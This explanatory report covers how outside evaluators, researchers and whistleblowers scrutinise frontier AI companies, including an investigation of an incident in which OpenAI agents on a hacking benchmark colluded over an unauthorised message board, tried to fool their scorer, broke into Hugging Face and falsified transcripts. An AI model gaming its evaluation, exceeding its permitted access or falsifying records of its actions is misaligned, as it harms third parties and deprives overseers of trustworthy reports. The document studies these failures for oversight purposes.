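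OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is compatible with the contract Reuters saw, because a company can control every confidential fact in a report without approving the full text. How much this differs from full approval in practice depends on how broadly the contract defines "confidential" and who settles disagreements. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the foundation's board, so no outsider makes the final decision.

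### The minimum conditions in the evaluators' letter

Before these talks became public, evaluators had set out their own terms in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It eventually gathered more than 200 signatures, including those of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Brundage, and staff from METR and Transluce. Some signatories would benefit from the access they ask for, although others, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, are academics.

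The letter lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
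3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and contract terms. They can speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board, and redaction is limited in time and restricted to protecting intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
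5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter is not legally binding, and the agreements that followed meet its conditions unevenly. The details about METR come from NDTV and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and the details about the two groups at OpenAI come mainly from their own announcements.

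| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the published evidence | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Access like a senior employee's | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
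| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Employees on an approved list | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Openness about limits | Can publicly dispute redactions | Can explain its conditions and any refusal to confirm a fact | Will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |

METR's terms come closest to the letter. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted access that it says is "not comparable" to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Evaluators have little bargaining power when their only choices are partial access or none, and a less demanding competitor may replace a group that refuses.

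Accenture's position at Anthropic conflicts with the first condition because the two companies have the kind of outside business relationship that the signatories wanted to exclude. They have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This doesn't show that Accenture's specialists at Faculty will soften their findings.

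All three agreements in the table allow evaluators to explain what limited their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to its pilot. If evaluators report that the company refused access to certain records, readers can lower their confidence accordingly, though they still won't know what the records contained.

### The companies' case for control

The companies have real secrets to protect. A competitor that learned how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its best model could save a lot of time and money, and a company can't recover a secret once it appears in a report. Evaluators often need the same information a rival would want. For instance, to judge whether training encouraged a model to deceive, an evaluator has to know how the company rewarded the model.

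The September pledges combined employee-level access with a journalist's freedom to report on the company. Employees with the same access have no right to publish, and few businesses in any industry offer outsiders both. Evaluators may also work for rivals, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

Companies also have privacy and security reasons to limit access. Customers never agreed to let an evaluator read their conversations, and details of a safeguard would help an attacker. The letter's signatories accept redactions for all these reasons.

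The companies also hope to sell shares to the public at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars. American securities law restricts what a company may say while it prepares an offering, and an evaluator who learns that an important model is late or unsafe has information that investors would pay for. It is therefore reasonable to ban trading on inside information and to time announcements carefully. But the same law requires a company to tell investors about material risks. If an evaluator finds a serious safety problem shortly before an offering, the company has an unusually strong financial motive to delay the news, even though investors have a particularly strong claim to know it.

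AI companies and outside evaluators both accept that some material must stay secret, but they disagree about who decides which material, how long the secrecy lasts, and whether the evaluator may tell readers that a redaction matters. Standard contracts with a fixed deadline and an outside arbitrator would settle these disagreements without exposing any trade secrets, though a company could still refuse to sign one.

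### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a public model without signing an evaluator's contract, but every user accepts the developer's terms of service. These generally prohibit trying to bypass safeguards or produce harmful material, which safety testers often have to do. A company can suspend an account automatically, without knowing whether the user is a criminal or a researcher. A researcher suspended partway through a study may be unable to repeat the experiment or check whether the company has fixed the fault.

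In March 2024, researchers asked AI companies to change this in an open letter. ReadWrite reported that more than 200 people had signed it, including the computer scientist Percy Liang and the journalist Julia Angwin. They said that fear of bans and lawsuits had a "chilling effect" on research. OpenAI had recently accused *The New York Times* of hacking for trying to show that ChatGPT could reproduce the newspaper's articles. OpenAI made the claim in a copyright lawsuit, not a dispute over safety research, but it suggested how a company might describe unwelcome testing.

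The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, adds to the uncertainty. It penalises people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information on a computer doesn't break this law by obtaining it for an improper purpose. The decision makes it harder to treat a breach of the terms of service as a crime, but the court did not settle whether contract terms alone can define the limits of a person's access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it may not protect someone who tests a model for racial bias, because racial bias isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

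Copyright law poses a separate problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company might argue that a jailbreak does this, but the argument is uncertain because a jailbreak normally changes what a model writes without opening its code. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused researchers' request for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office had advised the refusal because it concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. That reasoning supports the view that account bans deter more testing than copyright law does.

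The policy proposal published with the 2024 letter called for a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the first, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The second would protect their accounts. To do this, the company could let universities or another trusted body vet researchers, or give suspended users an explanation and a fair appeal. The signatories also wanted a direct way to report faults. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that without one, researchers could influence a company only through public "gotcha" moments.

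A legal promise alone would leave a large gap, because a company that agrees not to sue could still suspend a researcher's account after the third jailbreak, before the study is finished. Promising to keep every tester's account open would also be risky, because a criminal could claim to be doing research. The proposal therefore relies on vetting or appeals.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Around the time of the letter, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research that its clients can adopt. Reward schemes help researchers who want to report a jailbreak, but each company decides which faults qualify and may require the finder to keep them secret.

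The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the broadest commitment of this kind. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing it and publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. But evaluators have to apply and meet criteria that the company sets, so the code doesn't automatically protect an uninvited user in California. That user still depends mainly on company policy and on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges.

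### Employees who want to speak

Employees can see problems that outside evaluators' contracts exclude or their tests miss. But employees also sign confidentiality agreements, and at AI companies much of their pay may be in shares. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from those terms. Because the agreements had covered criticism as well as secrets, someone who signed could not safely have called the company careless, even without disclosing anything confidential.

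In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed, as long as those employees protected trade secrets where possible. They said that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

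California has since dealt with part of this problem through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not silence or punish these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

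The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential reporting channel. A U.S. federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than California law in some respects. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and no employment agreement could waive its protections.

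SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't list embedded evaluators or journalists. An Anthropic employee who speaks to METR therefore relies mainly on the company's encouragement to do so, and an OpenAI employee who contacts Apollo without approval has less assurance. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed before the November agreements later said they feared the company was retreating from its pledge on embedded evaluators. The evaluators are not the developer's employees, so SB 53 doesn't protect them if they disclose information their contract requires them to keep secret.

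## What happened when outsiders investigated OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 had also communicated with one another without permission. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. About five weeks after the two groups published their report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including the investigators' main technical contact.

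### The terms

METR had already urged AI companies in late July to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for the analysis. They agreed on terms on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced the work the same day.

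Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the investigators could address: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

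The agreement did not cover three other subjects METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. They therefore had no mandate to say whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner or if its fixes would work.

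OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from those first ten days. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the period.

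The investigators could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it meant the investigators couldn't put the model back in a similar situation, change one condition and see whether it behaved differently.

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work in general language. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

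### Two days become six

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They spent six days there over three visits because the first sets of data were incomplete.

| Visit | Material available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
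| 5 to 6 August | The same transcripts, with more explanation of how OpenAI had chosen them | A better account of the agents' reasoning, and evidence that most of the activity was missing |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,200 transcripts from a simple search, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | A nearly complete record, a detailed chronology and the discovery of falsified transcripts |

After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They offered to continue without the additional data if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling all the data would take substantial extra time.

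During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15 authors. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed course, but it did so after the investigators had written in a draft report that they were probably seeing only a minority of the activity.

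On the third visit, the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages and traced 99 to an agent in their data. They concluded that the agents they could see had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one miss in 100 is compatible with other agents having produced nearly 5% of the activity. Some transcripts also had pieces missing, so the investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

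The investigators discovered only on this last visit that agents had falsified records. They had more data by then, but they may also have needed more time. If the earlier set of 285 transcripts was representative, about 20 of them would have contained falsified records. A two-day investigation would have missed one of the report's main findings.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

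The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. According to Greenblatt (2026) in a summary for Redwood, they had a method that worked for every task within four hours. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating.

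OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they organised large joint projects to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects.

The agents' reasoning showed that they often knew the attack was outside their task. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, though none did.

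Agents deliberately falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. For example, an agent would appear to run one command while the transcript showed the output of another. The falsifications investigators found were small, obvious tests, and seemed meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. But transcripts were the investigators' main evidence, and future auditors can't assume that an agent's record of its own actions is accurate.

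### What they could not establish

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators couldn't read them all in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as trying to deceive humans, and rate the most relevant passages. Other copies of the model then read a selection and wrote conclusions, which the investigators checked where they could. These copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the 12 searches the investigators had no time to read much of it.

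GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the episode, its review suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the behaviour.

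GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught it. Their estimates of how rarely agents tried to deceive humans depend on this model, so they deserve less confidence than the counts of messages and participants. But the investigators say that without AI assistance, the work would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

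The investigators found no agent that had successfully altered its transcript after the fact, but could not rule out that one had. They also did not know why many agents, including all the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or how the agents would have submitted their answers if they had kept running.

### OpenAI's comments on the drafts

OpenAI gave four rounds of feedback or redactions between 2 and 24 August. In response, the investigators made corrections and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Their private report had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model.

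The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The statement is useful because the investigators had seen the full text and could have contradicted it. But no similar statement is possible about emphasis and tone. Without the earlier drafts, an outsider can't tell whether a change in emphasis corrected an exaggeration or softened a criticism.

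The investigators' concern about deterring future invitations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, which gave readers a reason to ask whether they had withheld or altered findings. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions, and no evidence has emerged that they did either.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticised *Brief independent investigation*. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI had power over the text, but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another objected that the team was far too small and had used a model involved in the incident to analyse the evidence.

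### What the outsiders added

OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and their task didn't include checking its claims. OpenAI had used their work in its analysis, so the published reports don't always show who discovered what. For example, the investigators didn't discover the message board, which OpenAI had described at a security conference on 5 August.

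The outsiders' clearest contribution was to measure how many agents took part and how they cooperated. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) contrasted the count of about 700 with an earlier impression that only one or two agents were responsible. The investigators also published their tests of whether the data were complete, so readers can judge how far to trust the numbers.

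The investigators also concluded that most agents were mainly interested in how the scorer worked. Early accounts had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI wrote that the agents expected to find relevant models, datasets and solutions there. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, so most showed both motives. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. The distinction matters because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that wants to manipulate the scoring.

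OpenAI's report covers a longer period and includes facts about the company's conduct that the investigators had no mandate to examine. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual network activity. They traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and repaired it, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

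OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts. But the public has only the company's account of why staff let the tests continue, and this is probably the part of the story where OpenAI had the most reason to care how it looked. For some technical details of the break-in, the investigators relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face. As the victim, Hugging Face could at least partly check OpenAI's account of those details.

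### The dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood. Balesni said he too had worked on the company's investigation of the attack.

The researchers gave their accounts in public posts on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

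Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied doing so. Wang said the stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries NPR's reporting, says none of the three responded to interview requests.

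OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter had mentioned, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The mention of that work suggests that contact with such a group was part of the case against at least one of them. The Wall Street Journal had reported the same allegation from unnamed sources, according to Mowshowitz.

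Neither side published evidence that would settle the dispute. In its October statements, OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled or who had received it. The researchers did not show that their safety views had caused the dismissals. METR declined to comment to NPR. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the researchers, accepted that legal and ethical constraints could keep a company from explaining even a justified dismissal.

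The effect on other staff is also uncertain. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were well placed to hear such concerns but also had an interest in the dispute, and no survey or statement from current staff confirms how widespread the fear was. Mowshowitz noted that people still at OpenAI had not commented, which could reflect fear, agreement with the company or ordinary discretion.

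Even a justified dismissal could discourage cooperation if nobody knew which conversation had been unauthorised. Without clear rules, an employee who has to explain confidential data to an investigator can't easily tell whether a helpful answer is allowed. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to state how staff may work with outside safety organisations. It also asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

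The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Some of that month's agreements list approved employees, which makes the rules clearer but leaves outsiders with fewer people to talk to.

### Access by invitation

OpenAI let the investigators in only eight days after it disclosed its models' role, while its own inquiry was still under way. No law required this, and Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not trigger California's reporting requirement. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts that it said were unredacted, and the investigators spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The company also raised their rate limit for processing data tenfold and turned off filters that had blocked their analysis. The investigators called the exercise an excellent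 precedent, and a supportive post on LessWrong described the result as much better than a report from the company alone.

Because the investigators were there by invitation, OpenAI could also decide when the investigation ended. If OpenAI had stopped the work after the planned two days, the investigators could have reported that their data were incomplete, but they couldn't have demanded the rest. Their freedom to describe the gaps gave them some influence because OpenAI wanted a credible report. They would have had less influence over a developer that didn't mind publishing a weak one.

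One of the LessWrong critics wanted the law to require access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates aircraft accidents, for AI incidents above a certain severity. An investigator with that access would not need the company's permission to ask why the tests continued after the June alert, and would have less reason to worry about being invited back. But the investigator would still need employees to explain the records, and those employees may be more cautious about what they say after the October dismissals.

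## Who pays the evaluators and whether there are enough of them

Jefferson Public Radio reports that evaluators have told California legislator Bauer-Kahan they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A developer that pays evaluators as well as controlling their access has a second way to influence them.

### How payment creates dependence

Apollo Research and the signatories of the evaluators' open letter rule out payment that depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues want the same rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report. Suppose a developer pays a firm $1 million a year for an audit and will probably hire it again in each of the next four years. A harsh report that loses the client would cost the firm $4 million in future fees, even if the contract guarantees this year's fee.

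The danger grows when one client provides much of a firm's income. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the warning level. A firm that audited only frontier developers, each paying the same, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many willing developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or auditors who also do other work.

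A large accounting or consulting firm can easily meet the 10% limit, but Arthur Andersen also met it while auditing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other services, together less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen looked the other way rather than upset a valuable client. The consulting fees made Enron a more valuable client, but even without them Andersen would have had reason to protect the audit fee.

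The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit. It also made lead audit partners give up a client after five years. Under the act, a firm can't audit a company if one of the firm's auditors took a top financial job there within a year of working on its audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

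An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence than a single scandal can of how much the method of payment matters. Factories there hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

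Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The true share was 59%, according to the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method of payment contributed on its own. A chimney reading is also easier for a second team to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than Enron that auditors' incentives affect what they report.

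### Staff with shares, or hopes of a job

Many people qualified to audit frontier AI own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there. They may be unable to sell them quickly while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts. Similarly, someone who has recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit.

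Hopes of a future job are harder to detect. AEF-1, the evaluators' common standard, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One person on METR's November review of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist could still show that nobody on the review also worked for Anthropic. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

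Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

These examples show gaps in the standard, but they don't show that anyone distorted a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so readers of the review could take the talks into account.

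### The money in the field

METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which is stricter than its earlier policy. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, had written that METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and stayed below half of its funding.

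In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to the tax filing CNBC cites. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic funding initiative, more than the contributions METR recorded for that year.

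Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, and says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate. It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Fees could let evaluators grow without finding a rich donor, but they create the dependence on repeat business that METR avoids.

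Commercial firms are growing too. Vals AI, a startup that tests how models perform on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accenture, a far larger company, plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's $71 million in commitments. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for most of its revenue, so losing one client would hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator. But its joint business group with Anthropic resembles the mix of auditing and other business that Congress restricted after Enron.

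### How many people can do the work

Nobody has published a proper count of qualified frontier AI auditors. The best available figure is Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred full-time staff, which includes people who don't do evaluations themselves and leaves out consultants and most academics. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October.

Apollo Research's six-person pilot at OpenAI will take the equivalent of two years of one person's work. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had two resident teams of six, the teams would need 72 people. A field of a few hundred could supply that many, but would have fewer people left to develop new tests, investigate incidents and work for governments.

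Smaller projects also take up scarce staff time. The three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system occupied one researcher each from METR and Redwood. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they wrote a 61-page internal report but had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published a summary. A full audit would require more kinds of expertise. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety.

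Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably audit most developers at the lower assurance levels by recruiting from related professions, but could not immediately audit all of them at the highest levels. Recruitment is expensive because developers want the same people. METR's founder called hiring the main limit on its work and said "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made fundraising more important. More money would help, but new employees also need time to learn how to examine a frontier developer.

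### Philanthropy

Donations let an evaluator refuse a developer's money and don't require a new law, but donors can influence what it studies or stop giving. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that putting a charity between an AI company and an evaluator doesn't remove the company's influence, because some wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities. METR, for example, credits funding recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

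Employees' donations can create a similar link. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal gifts. Transluce had received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. But it is now assessing OpenAI, and a donor with Anthropic shares could benefit if it published a critical report. The percentages count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they leave out former employees who may still hold shares.

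Transluce promises to disclose such funding alongside its findings, which helps readers judge a report. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees removes more of the conflict of interest, but few evaluators may be able to afford it. Donors' interests can also change, so philanthropy is an unreliable way to fund audits that should continue for decades.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. They estimated in July 2025 that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million. If one company alone contributed $10 million, that would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits at the minimum estimated price of $1 million each. Audits at the lower levels would therefore be a small expense for the largest developers.

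Companies could start such a fund voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie compare it to TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a boiler explosion killed one person at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. But AI companies may have less reason to pay for strict inspections than factory owners did, because a factory owner whose boiler exploded could lose the factory, whereas outsiders might suffer most of the harm from an AI disaster.

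Contributors could also pressure a voluntary fund by threatening to leave or by influencing its management. To reduce this risk, Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund. A compulsory levy would make it harder for companies to leave, but would need legislation. American listed companies already pay compulsory fees that support the accounting regulator, the PCAOB.

Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. She compares direct payment by developers to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has said that funding should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, though it currently pays Accenture directly. A fund would stop developers from choosing the most lenient assessor, but without legal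 powers, the fund couldn't make developers give access to the assessors it chose.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to move to a different company after a set period. That would limit how familiar they become with any one company, but the field is so small that the same few groups would keep returning to the same few companies.

### Assignment by a public body

A public body could assign auditors to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. An auditor would then gain nothing by building a reputation for leniency among developers. Developers could agree to this by contract, but binding an unwilling developer would require a law. Developers could then lobby the public body over which auditors it approves or how often it replaces them.

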